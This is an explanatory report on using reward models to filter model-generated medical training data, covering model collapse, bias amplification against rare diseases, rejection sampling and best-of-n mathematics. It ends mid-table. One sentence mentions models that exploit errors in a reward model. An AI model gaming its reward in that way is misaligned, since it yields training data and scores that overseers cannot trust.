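# Reward-model filtering of model-generated training data, and the risk of bias amplification and model collapse in medical AI

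## What generated training data is, and what collapse and bias amplification mean

Generated training data are examples that a model produces for training, in place of examples recorded from people. Many papers call them synthetic data. In medicine they include invented clinical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, question-and-answer pairs and artificial X-ray images. Because the quality of these examples varies, some developers use a second model, called a reward model, to give each one a numerical score, and train only on those that score well. Researchers dispute whether models trained on generated data get better or slowly get worse, and the answer may differ between common and rare diseases.

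Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text or images, which produces a base model with broad but unspecialised knowledge. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set, such as a collection of radiological images, to improve it in one field. Fine-tuning takes a great deal of human labour because people have to write or label the examples. Generated data can replace part of that work.

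### Why medicine uses generated data

Privacy is the most obvious motive for generating training data. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, researchers working with Spanish-language health records wanted to fine-tune and publish a model without leaking anything about patients. They gave Llama3-70B, an openly available language model, short phrases that they had checked by hand for identifying details, and had it write sentences around them in the style of a clinician's notes. They did not give it any patient records. Privacy protection is weaker when the generator is trained on real records. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, a systematic review, warns that synthetic data can still disclose patient information through memorised records and rare combinations of attributes, so patients with the most unusual histories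 are the most exposed.

Specialist labels are also expensive. *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection* describes a tool, trained without expert annotation, that finds mentions of parole and probation in the clinical notes of US veterans.

Rare conditions pose another problem, because a model can label every patient healthy and still look accurate if very few patients in the dataset have the condition. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* describes this pattern in routine clinical prediction, with high apparent accuracy and almost no ability to detect the rare outcome. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* discusses a remedy in which a language model writes more examples of the rare condition until the classes are closer to balance.

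Generated data are hardest to get right for the cases where they are most in demand. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, point out that diagnostic value in medicine is concentrated in rare diseases, atypical presentations and subtle abnormalities. A typical scan seldom changes what a doctor does. But a generator trained on only a few cases of a disease has little to draw on when a developer asks it for five hundred more.

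Most of this work is still small and simple. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 biomedical studies published between 2020 and April 2025. Forty used closed commercial models such as GPT-4 through a paid interface, and most of the datasets held fewer than 10,000 examples. The review classes 40 of the studies as training on generated data alone and 15 as combining it with real data.

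### Three situations that are easy to confuse

"Training on AI output" can describe quite different practices, and evidence about one transfers poorly to another.

Developers can deliberately train a model on selected generated data. They generate more examples than they need, score or check them, and train on the better ones. The examples are self-generated if the model about to be trained, or a copy of it, produced them, and teacher-generated if a different, usually stronger model did.

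Drift occurs when model output becomes training data without anyone intending it. Software drafts a radiology report, the report goes into the patient's file, and years later a developer trains a model on many such files. He et al. give the example of a patient with a small pneumothorax (a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity) whose AI-assisted reports repeatedly read "no acute findings". The error stays in the record, and in a later training set it counts as evidence that such a chest is normal. He et al. also note that 31.5% of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in clinical workflows by 2024.

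Distillation means training a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it cheap and efficient, and mentions highly capable models fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. The student may inherit the teacher's blind spots, but a single pass of distillation doesn't let errors compound over many rounds. A round is one pass of generating data, optionally selecting from it, and retraining.

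Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, similarly distinguish between a web that fills up with generated text, fields such as health records where real data are hard to obtain, and distillation. They also note that these settings can overlap, because a student model's output can end up online and later help train its teacher. The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence, because the best-known warnings come from experiments in which models were repeatedly trained on unselected output from earlier models in the same line. This differs from a medical team using GPT-4 to generate 5,000 notes and training a small classifier on them once.

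### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of model collapse, a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training set of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

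Their main experiment with language models used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They first fine-tuned the model on the real text. Then they split that text into blocks of 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and generated another, and the process repeated for several rounds. They scored the models by their perplexity on real text, which measures how badly a model predicts that text. With no real data kept after the first round, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, performance fell only slightly.

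Later models wrote more passages to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, and also some that it would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant passage on architecture, while the ninth-round model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

A rise from 20 to 28 is a real loss, but the model is still far from useless. The procedure may also have made the loss larger than ordinary generation would have. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations. Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that conservative settings of this general kind remove rare events from the output before any retraining begins.

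Rare cases disappear first because of sampling error, the most important of the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues name. Suppose one clinical note in 10,000 concerns a certain disease, and every round produces 10,000 notes. The expected number of notes on that disease is one, and the chance that there are none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on those notes, a disease that has no notes cannot come back. Shumailov and colleagues prove that this idealised process, if it continues indefinitely, ends with every example identical, and that a kind of case with an original share of *q* disappears with probability 1 − *q*, which is 99.99% for the disease in this example.

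Total collapse may be very far off. In *Position*, a critique of the collapse literature, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the same mathematical model to estimate how many rounds it would take. The number grows with the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety, and for web-scale data they put it in the trillions. This is reassuring about the loss of all variety, but much less so about the disease above, which has a better than one-in-three chance of disappearing after a single round.

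The second source of error is limited capacity: a model may be unable to represent the true pattern however much data it gets. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data drawn from two. The third is imperfect training, meaning error introduced by the learning procedure. These two sources are less directly linked to the loss of rare cases, because either can create false cases as well as erase real ones. Still, ordinary training minimises average error, and a pattern that appears once in 10,000 examples contributes almost nothing to that average. A model short of capacity or training time can fail to learn the pattern with little effect on its score.

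Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variety, and the disappearance of rare cases. They show that these differences lead researchers to disagree over identical results. For example, when Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator in a loop, its error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. They called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same curve as showing that collapse had been avoided, since the error had stopped rising.

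From here on, model collapse means a loss of quality and variety, starting with rare cases, when developers repeatedly train models on model output. Schaeffer and colleagues list a similar definition, the disappearance of real tail data, and take this form of collapse seriously. They think catastrophic failure of future web-scale models is unlikely, but they expect some rare cases to be lost and say nobody knows how many or how fast.

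The risk of collapse depends heavily on what happens to the old data. Replacing data means discarding earlier data each round and training only on the newest output. Accumulating data means keeping all the real and generated data and adding to it, which in theory and in most experiments stops the average error from growing without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues call replacement unrealistic because people don't delete existing web data after training a model. That is a fair point about web-scale pretraining, which they had in mind, but it is less convincing in medicine, where a team may receive a generated dataset precisely because privacy rules keep the real notes inside the hospital. If that team trains a model on the dataset and passes on only the model's output, the next team is much closer to replacement. Wu and colleagues reach a compatible result for several standard statistical methods,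 in which error stays under control as long as every model receives information, directly or through other models, from a reliable source.

### Bias amplification, with or without collapse

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) defines bias amplification as a model making certain predictions at a higher rate for some groups than expected from the training data. For example, if women make up 60% of the migraine patients in the training notes but 80% of those in the notes a model generates, the model has enlarged an existing skew. Bias amplification is hard to measure. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) criticised the first widely used metric for mixing up different kinds of amplification and ignoring how common each group was to begin with. This report uses the term broadly, for any growth of a skew between groups of patients or kinds of case, whether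 from data to model or from one round to the next.

A model's average error can fall even as its error on rare cases grows. In a made-up example, a disease accounts for 1% of cases, and a model errs on 20% of those and 10% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 10.1%. After retraining, it errs on 80% of the disease cases and 9% of the rest, so the overall rate falls to 9.7%. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the same problem as a difference between population risk, the expected error over all real data, and tail risk, the expected error on the improbable part.

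Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for this in a real but non-medical training loop. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 short professional biographies written by people, spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, the next model trained on those, and the loop ran for five rounds with no quality filter. The researchers had each model read real biographies and choose between the right profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. Their gap score summarises how much the rate of correct answers differs between women and men.

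They ran four versions of the loop. In one, every round restarted from the same initial model, and the prompts contained three human-written biographies as examples. By the fourth round, accuracy had risen from 80.05% to 83.36%, but the gap score had also risen, from 13.18 to 19.66, which a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed.

The model did get worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where its score fell from 42.14 to 39.42. Perplexity improved, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may mean only that the text had become easier to predict. The gap also did not grow steadily in every version. When the same model kept training on its own output with the same kind of prompt, the gap score reached 18.82 in the second round but was back at 13.45 by the fifth. By then accuracy had dropped to 71.66% and MMLU to 24.63,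 which is roughly what guessing would give, so the gap may have narrowed because the model had become worse for everyone.

In *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*, the generated records replicated the predictive performance of the real data, but nearly every run of the generator produced too many women compared with the real patients. The researchers also found signs that the generator had strengthened the features that distinguish the sexes. The generator had not collapsed, but its output was skewed in a way that a test of predictive performance would miss. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* cites recent reviews of healthcare data that similarly warn that careless augmentation can worsen performance for minority groups while the overall figures improve.

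Generated data can also reduce bias and improve performance. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), pretraining classifiers on generated chest X-rays improved overall accuracy and cut the gap in underdiagnosis between the best- and worst-served groups by 19.3% on average. Rao and colleagues' FairPlay system generates extra records for under-represented patients. It raised a standard score for predicting deaths by up to 21% and narrowed the differences between groups. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* acknowledges that it is not yet clear what separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones.

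How developers select the data is one plausible part of the answer. A reward model that detects errors could remove the false "no acute findings" before anyone trains on it. But if it scores typical cases higher because they resemble its own training data, each round of selection will discard unusual presentations along with the mistakes. The acceptance rate, which is the share of generated examples of a given disease or patient group that survives selection, would then be the number to watch. The question to answer from the evidence is whether selection by a reward model prevents collapse and bias amplification, only delays them, or causes them.

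## How a reward model selects training data

When a reward model selects training data, the effect on examples of rare diseases depends mostly on the details of the procedure, such as whether the developer compares answers only with other answers to the same question or pools the answers to all questions.

### The procedure

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual steps, which researchers call rejection sampling:

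1. Choose the prompts and train a reward model. A prompt is the text that the generator responds to, such as a clinical question or an instruction to write a discharge note for a patient with heart failure.
2. Sample several candidate responses to each prompt.
3. Score every candidate with the reward model.
4. Select candidates by their scores and remove duplicates.
5. Fine-tune the model on the candidates that remain.

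The developer can then start another round with the retrained model as the generator. The textbook also warns that the literature documents few of the practical choices, including which prompts to use and how to pick a reward model.

The number of candidates per prompt varies a lot. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report on models for robots and other physical-world agents, describes four, while Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 in *Is it RL or Data?*. Selection is limited to what the generator wrote, so if none of four notes describes an atypical presentation, no scoring rule can keep one that does. Developers get more variety by raising the temperature, which flattens the generator's probabilities so that it picks unlikely words more often. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as the model learned them. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the best temperature was 1.2 to 1.3 when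 sampling between 10 and 100 responses from a version of Meta's chat model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

Chaudhry removed exact copies, which is easy to automate, but duplicates in meaning are harder to find. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a language model's candidates often differ in wording but hardly at all in meaning. If twenty differently worded notes described the same ordinary pneumonia, a search for exact copies would keep them all.

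A developer training over several rounds must also choose which model to train in each round. In Proskurina and colleagues' experiments with unfiltered loops, accuracy held up better when every round restarted from the same initial model. The *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* team also returned to a clean pretrained checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) before training on the selected data.

### How developers train a reward model

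Most reward models are language models with a changed final layer, which outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next word. The most common training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Developers then use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, to turn two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

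Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If they are 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or 73%. The training loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people preferred, so the loss is 0.31 if they preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

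The resulting scores are useful but far from reliable. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on a dataset of 112,000 such pairs. It picked the preferred response in 75.48% of the pairs held back for testing, although some of the labels on the pairs it got wrong were probably debatable.

The pairwise loss also doesn't ensure that scores are comparable across prompts. It depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 2.0 on a question about asthma may therefore not mean the same as 2.0 on a question about a rare metabolic disorder. In practice, the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, which gives its scores some common scale, but the developer can't assume that this scale is reliable.

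Regression avoids this problem by training on absolute grades. Each example has a target number, and the loss is the squared difference between the target and the model's score, so predicting 8 for an example graded 10 gives a loss of 4. *MedGR²* (Zhi, Guo and Li, 2025) trained a medical reward model this way on four grades. But someone has to decide what deserves a 10 and what deserves a 6, consistently across very different cases.

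Both methods can give a whole response a single score, which can hide an error in the middle. Suppose a model reasons that a patient with fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis, decides to delay antibiotics until every test result is back, and ends with the correct diagnosis. A score based on the diagnosis would be high even though the delay could kill the patient. *B-STaR* (2024) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score the final output, from process reward models, which score each reasoning step. Step-by-step labels are expensive if people write them. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) inferred them from a tree search over possible reasoning steps and used the inferred scores to improve the process reward model each round. The paper showed this only for mathematics and listed dialogue and other tasks without a known correct answer as open problems.

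More recently, developers have used language models as judges. In the simplest version, they prompt a strong general model to grade or rank responses. They can also train a model specifically to judge, which is called a generative reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the generative reward model reads a conversation and two candidate responses, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks the two. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the helpfulness scores run from 1 to 5 and the ranking from 1 (first response far better) to 6 (second far better). NVIDIA's researchers preferred this design because several studies had found that generative reward models handle unfamiliar material better than Bradley–Terry models.

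DeepSeek dropped single-number reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model in training also acts as its own generative reward model, guided by written rubrics. DeepSeek's researchers describe the scoring as highly robust and say it needs little human annotation. That is attractive where specialist labels are scarce, but a model that doesn't know a disease can present in an unusual way may make the same mistake both when it writes an answer and when it judges that answer.

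### Which answers each rule keeps

A selection rule uses the scores to choose which candidates enter the training set. Best of *n* keeps the highest-scoring of *n* candidates for each prompt. A top-share rule pools the candidates for all prompts and keeps a fixed fraction, such as the highest-scoring quarter. A fixed threshold keeps every candidate above a certain score.

The table below applies them to invented scores for two clinical questions. The common question concerns a healthy young woman with burning on urination. The rare one concerns a man with high blood pressure and attacks of headache, sweating and palpitations. This is the classic pattern of phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour usually of the adrenal gland. Doctors test for it by measuring metanephrines, which are breakdown products of adrenaline and related hormones.

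| Question | Candidate answer | Score | Best of 4 | Top quarter | Above 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Bladder infection; short course of antibiotics | 0.92 | kept | kept | kept |
| Common | Bladder infection; test urine, then treat | 0.86 | – | kept | kept |
| Common | Bladder infection; drink more and wait | 0.74 | – | – | kept |
| Common | Kidney stone; order a CT scan | 0.35 | – | – | – |
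| Rare | Panic attacks; refer for therapy | 0.61 | kept | – | – |
| Rare | Phaeochromocytoma; measure metanephrines | 0.58 | – | – | – |
| Rare | Migraine; start a preventive drug | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| Rare | Overactive thyroid; test thyroid hormones | 0.33 | – | – | – |

Best of 4 keeps one answer to each question, while the top quarter keeps two answers to the common question and none to the rare one. The threshold keeps three answers, all to the common question, so the acceptance rates are 75% for the common question and 0% for the rare one. A developer who looked only at the training set's average score would prefer the top quarter (0.89) to best of 4 (0.77) and would not see that the rare question had disappeared.

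Best of 4 keeps an answer to the rare question, but it is the wrong one. The reward model scored panic attacks slightly higher than the tumour, perhaps because panic attacks are a much more common explanation for these symptoms. So best of *n* keeps an example for every prompt, even if the example is bad. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 would keep both the correct answer and the wrong one.

Which answers pass the threshold also depends on an arbitrary offset in a pairwise reward model's scores. Adding 0.20 to all four scores for the rare question would not change the Bradley–Terry loss, but two of the four answers would now pass. Dong and colleagues instead rank responses within each prompt, partly because this makes the method less sensitive to the scale of the scores. The threshold of −0.1 used in a stable setting in *B-STaR* is meaningful only for that reward model.

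Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, analyse a gentler rule, which keeps each candidate with a probability equal to its score. With the scores in the table, this rule would keep on average 2.9 answers to the common question and 1.9 to the rare one, with about a 7% chance of keeping none for the rare question. It also lets more bad answers through. Yang and colleagues prove that if every round uses the same number of selected examples, the model's expected reward can stay below the best achievable level, because the random noise in each update never shrinks. Increasing the number over successive rounds avoids this. However, they measure success by the reward itself, so the result doesn't help if the reward model undervalues unusual cases.

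In real experiments, filtering often leaves prompts with no training example. In *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a model wrote eight responses to each of 6,000 prompts, and a program kept the first correct response to each prompt. This produced examples for 1,912 prompts (31.87%). Training on those examples lowered the model's test score from 0.237 to 0.211.

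Chaudhry's experiment shows a milder version of the problem, in which hard prompts get some examples, but very few. The task was to solve made-up counting problems, each with a single whole number as the answer, and a program checked every response. Of the 100 prompts, 34 were hard, meaning that the base model had solved them at most once in eight attempts. Only 595 of the 7,961 training examples selected came from those 34 prompts. About 9% of the responses to them were accepted, against 58% for the other prompts, and five prompts had no correct response in 192 attempts.

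A generator trained on few examples of a disease will probably get it wrong more often, and a rule that keeps only correct answers will then reduce that disease's share of the next training set. Rare diseases are not always hard, though, since a textbook case can be easy for a model trained on the textbook.

Some developers drop hard prompts on purpose. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) excluded every prompt for which no candidate passed, to keep wrong reasoning out of the data and to avoid training on tasks far beyond the model's current ability. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on the GLM family of Chinese open-weight models, instead removed the half of the prompts with the shortest responses, presumably the easier ones, and scores on mathematics and science rose by 2% to 4%. Later reinforcement learning also used problems that a model had failed in all of eight attempts but had solved at least once in 512.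 The extra attempts matter because a model that gets a question right 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance of producing a correct answer in eight attempts and a 99.4% chance in 512.

That only works if something can recognise the correct answer. A simpler precaution is to rebalance the data after filtering. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA translated safety examples into six languages, translated them back, and discarded those whose similarity to the original was below 0.8. This removed 10% to 15% of the examples in each language. The team then sampled the remaining examples so that each language was equally represented. A medical developer could do the same with diseases or patient groups, if enough examples from each group remained after filtering.

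### How far best of n moves the output

Selection changes what the next model learns to write, and for best of *n* there is a simple limit on the size of the change in one round. Researchers measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For best of *n* it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

With *n* = 4, the limit is 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). It grows slowly with *n*, to 1.84 nats at *n* = 16 and 3.62 at *n* = 100.

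The formula can be derived by ranking each possible response by its percentile *u* in the generator's own distribution of scores, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single response is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of *n* responses falls below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density at *u* is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*. The average of log *u* is −1/*n*, so the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

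The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved the bound and showed how loose it can be. In its simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best of 4 returns the bad one only if all four samples are bad, which has a probability of 1/16. The true divergence is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As *n* increases, the true value never exceeds 0.69, but the formula grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when every output is very improbable and *n* is modest, which is normally the case for text as long as a clinical note.

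A small divergence protects rare cases very poorly. If 1% of a generator's notes about a patient with chest pain describe a torn aorta, deleting all of them and leaving the others in proportion moves the distribution by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Best-of-4 sampling can also nearly eliminate rare cases in a single round. If notes about unusual causes make up 10% of the output and always score lower than the rest, one is selected only when all four candidates are about unusual causes, so their share falls to 0.01%.

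Best of *n* also cannot raise the share of a rare output by much. If the generator produces a correct answer 1% of the time, that answer appears among four candidates 3.9% of the time. Even a perfect reward model cannot raise its share of the selected outputs above 3.9%.

Naming the disease in the prompt removes much of this danger, because best of *n* then has to keep one note about a torn aorta for every prompt that asks for one. Within each prompt, it can still discard unusual presentations of the disease in favor of typical ones.

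### Selection compared with reinforcement learning

A developer can also use the score for reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly writes responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In selection, the score only decides which examples enter a fixed dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning follows, and the rejected responses have no effect on it.

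Chaudhry compared selection with reinforcement learning on the counting problems, using the same small model, prompts and answer-checking program for both. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares each response with the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. It beat selection by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points on test problems, depending on the prompts. Most of the improvement over the base model came from hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of these, the models trained on selected data solved 23.3% to 29.7%, and the models trained with GRPO solved 40.7% to 58.0%. Repeating selection for three rounds, with fresh samples from the latest model, closed about 30% of the gap on one set of prompts.

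Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, got the opposite result for machine translation. Their selection method reached an average reward of 77.8 after one round of generation and 83.1 after two, compared with 71.6 for an older form of reinforcement learning. The two experiments are hard to compare because Gulcehre and colleagues measured success by a learned reward model's score, which the training was also meant to raise, whereas Chaudhry counted correct answers. Chaudhry's evidence is stronger on whether the model really improved, but it comes from a narrow artificial task with a perfect checker, which medical developers rarely have.

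GRPO does not help with prompts that the model always fails, either. If all the responses in a group get the same score, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

A practical advantage of selection in medicine is that people can read the resulting dataset before anyone trains on it. A team can count how many notes on each disease were in the pool and how many were kept. Gulcehre and colleagues similarly note that inspecting the data makes it easier to spot models that exploit errors in the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the responses change as the model does, so a team would have to repeat the check throughout training.

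### From known answers to learned scores

Researchers first used this method on questions with known answers. In *STaR* (2022), a language model wrote out reasoning for each problem. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process until performance stopped improving. They assumed that reasoning that ends in a correct answer is generally better. That is plausible, but this filter also keeps reasoning that reached the correct answer by a lucky guess.

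In April 2023, Dong and colleagues introduced RAFT, which selects training data using a learned reward score instead of a known answer. It samples several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, fine-tunes the model on the selected responses, and repeats until the reward levels off. Because it needs no answer key, it could work on open conversation. Meta used the same idea for Llama 2 that July, relying on rejection sampling alone for the early chat versions before adding reinforcement learning. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidate responses. Meta trained both that model and the smaller ones on the selected responses, so the data were self-generated for the largest model and teacher-generated for the rest.

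Gulcehre and colleagues published ReST in August 2023. They generated one large set of translations and fine-tuned on it several times, raising the reward threshold from 0.7 up to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that each pass used fewer and better examples. They also kept the original human data in the training set, which they said could prevent model collapse, among other things. In December, *Beyond Human Data* (2023) returned to a right-or-wrong reward for mathematics and code.

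Developers now combine the two kinds of verifier (anything that accepts or rejects generated examples). For GLM-4.5, the team first discarded repetitive or cut-off responses, then checked answers to objective questions for correctness and used reward models for subjective ones. *GLM-5* (2026) again lists rejection sampling among the sources of its fine-tuning data. The *Nemotron 3 Ultra* report (June 2026) describes using each kind of verifier for different tasks. For ordinary chat, NVIDIA had GLM-5 generate several responses to each prompt and used a generative reward model to pick the best. For programs that run on graphics chips, it compiled and ran each candidate, rejected any that gave wrong results, and kept the fastest of the rest.

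A reward model's score predicts what its human or machine graders would have preferred, so it can be wrong wherever they were wrong or gave few judgments. The model has no independent standard like a software test, which fails a program that gives the wrong result however well written the program looks.

Filtering most clinical free text has to rely on a reward model's predictions because there is no answer key. Unlike a multiple-choice exam question, a discharge summary has countless acceptable versions, and its worst flaw may be an omission. Checking a statement such as "no acute findings" requires the image, but an invented patient may have no image or chart. Software can test parts of a note, such as whether a dose is within the usual range or the diagnosis contradicts the medication list, but a note can pass these tests and still describe an illness that no real patient would have.

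For *UltraMedical* (2024), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues collected about 410,000 medical prompts and had GPT-4 write the answers. They checked its multiple-choice answers against the key, discarded the wrong ones, and had it try again with similar solved examples. Open-ended questions had no key. To train a reward model, they collected answers from eight models for about 100,000 prompts and asked GPT-4 to rank them. Because GPT-4 might favour its own answers, they used a newer version as the judge, but when several answers tied for first place, they still chose GPT-4's.

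Human experts could make these judgements, but they are expensive, which Zhi and colleagues give as a reason for automating the task. Experts also disagree with one another. Zhang and colleagues had three people with biomedical research experience review 1,000 of the ranked pairs for a test set. The reviewers removed pairs on which no two of them agreed and pairs in which both answers were wrong, leaving about 780. In 163 of the remaining pairs, the reviewers' preference differed from GPT-4's.

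## What the mathematics says about repeated selection

Small differences in acceptance rates compound over repeated rounds of selection. In a hypothetical example, notes about a rare disease make up 5% of a generator's output, and a filter accepts 40% of them and 60% of all other notes. Out of 10,000 notes, the filter keeps 200 of the 500 about the rare disease and 5,700 of the other 9,500, so the disease's share of the training set falls to 3.4%. If the next model trains only on those notes and writes new ones in the same proportions, the filter cuts the share again.

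Each round multiplies the ratio of rare-disease notes to all other notes by 40/60, or 2/3. The last column of the table shows the results when a quarter of each training set consists of real notes, 5% of them about the rare disease.

| Round | Rare share, no real data | Rare share, a quarter real data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
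| 4 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| Long run | 0% | 2.5% |

In general, the ratio of the two acceptance rates drives the drift. After *t* rounds without real data,

odds = starting odds × (acceptance rate for rare cases / acceptance rate for others)^t

The drift depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, not on how strict the filter is. A filter that accepts 4% of rare-disease notes and 6% of the others causes the same drift as one that accepts 40% and 60%. Even with rates of 55% and 60%, the rare share falls to 3.3% after five rounds. If the filter favours the rare disease, the rare share grows instead. The overall acceptance rate is a poor warning sign. With rates of 40% and 60%, it rises from 59.0% to 59.9% over the five rounds, which a developer could easily mistake for better notes.

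Real data stop the decline but do not undo it, because the filter keeps removing rare cases from the generated part. For a rare kind of case, the share settles near

f × q / (1 − (1 − f) × R)

where *f* is the real-data share, *q* is the disease's share of the real data, and *R* is the ratio of acceptance rates. In the example this gives 0.25 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.75 × 2/3), or 2.5%. With only 10% real data, the share would settle at about 1.3%. To hold it at 5% with a quarter real data, the developer would need a real portion in which about 10% of the notes concern the disease, twice its natural frequency.

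This calculation assumes that acceptance rates stay fixed and that the generator copies its training mix exactly. The size of the drift in real clinical data has to be measured, which He and colleagues attempted in a controlled experiment described later.

### When filtering improves a model

The illustration tracks only the mix of notes. It leaves out the reason for filtering, which is that accepted notes should be more accurate than rejected ones. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse accuracy in a setting simple enough for exact proofs. They use linear regression, which predicts a number *y* from a list of features *x*:

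y = xᵀθ* + ξ

Here θ* is the list of true weights, unknown to the developer, and ξ is random noise with variance σ². The developer first estimates the weights from a small real dataset. In each round, the current estimate generates new values of *y*, a verifier accepts or rejects each example, and the developer computes a new estimate from the accepted examples alone. These rounds do not use the real data directly, so this is replacement rather than accumulation.

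The verifier has its own centre, θ_c, which is its estimate of the weights. It accepts an example if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where σ_c is an allowance for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. The radius *r* controls its selectivity, and a smaller *r* means that it rejects more. Yi and colleagues assume that the true weights lie within *r* of the centre, so the verifier can be off-centre but not completely wrong. The developer sees only its yes-or-no answers.

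The expected squared error after one round then splits into three parts:

error = synthetic variance + verification variance + verification bias

Synthetic variance is noise from using a limited number of generated examples, and it shrinks towards zero as that number grows. Verification variance is the random error in the original estimate that remains after filtering. Verification bias is the systematic error that an off-centre verifier adds.

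The one-round theorem gives the size of each part. For each independent direction in the data, the error divided by σ² is approximately

m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/μ²

compared with 1/μ² for the estimate from real data alone. In this formula *n*₁ is the number of accepted examples, and μ² grows with the amount of real data. The other three quantities describe the noise left after filtering: *m*₁ is its mean, *m*₂ its variance and *m*₃ its third central moment, a measure of lopsidedness. If the verifier is unbiased, *m*₁ and *m*₃ are zero. Because *m*₂ is always below 1, enough generated examples will then bring the error below that of the real data.

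Suppose the true average systolic blood pressure in a group of patients is 120, individual readings have a standard deviation of 10, and the developer has 100 real readings that average 122. Generated readings will centre on 122. A verifier that accepts only readings from 110 to 130 rejects more high readings than low ones, so the accepted readings average about 120.6. This is closer to the true average because the verifier's range, which is centred on 120, adds information that the 100 real readings lacked.

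The next table applies Yi and colleagues' one-dimensional formulas to three such verifiers, assuming an unlimited supply of generated readings. The average of 100 real readings has an expected squared error of 1.0.

| Readings the verifier accepts | Verifier's centre | Squared error after one round | Squared error in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
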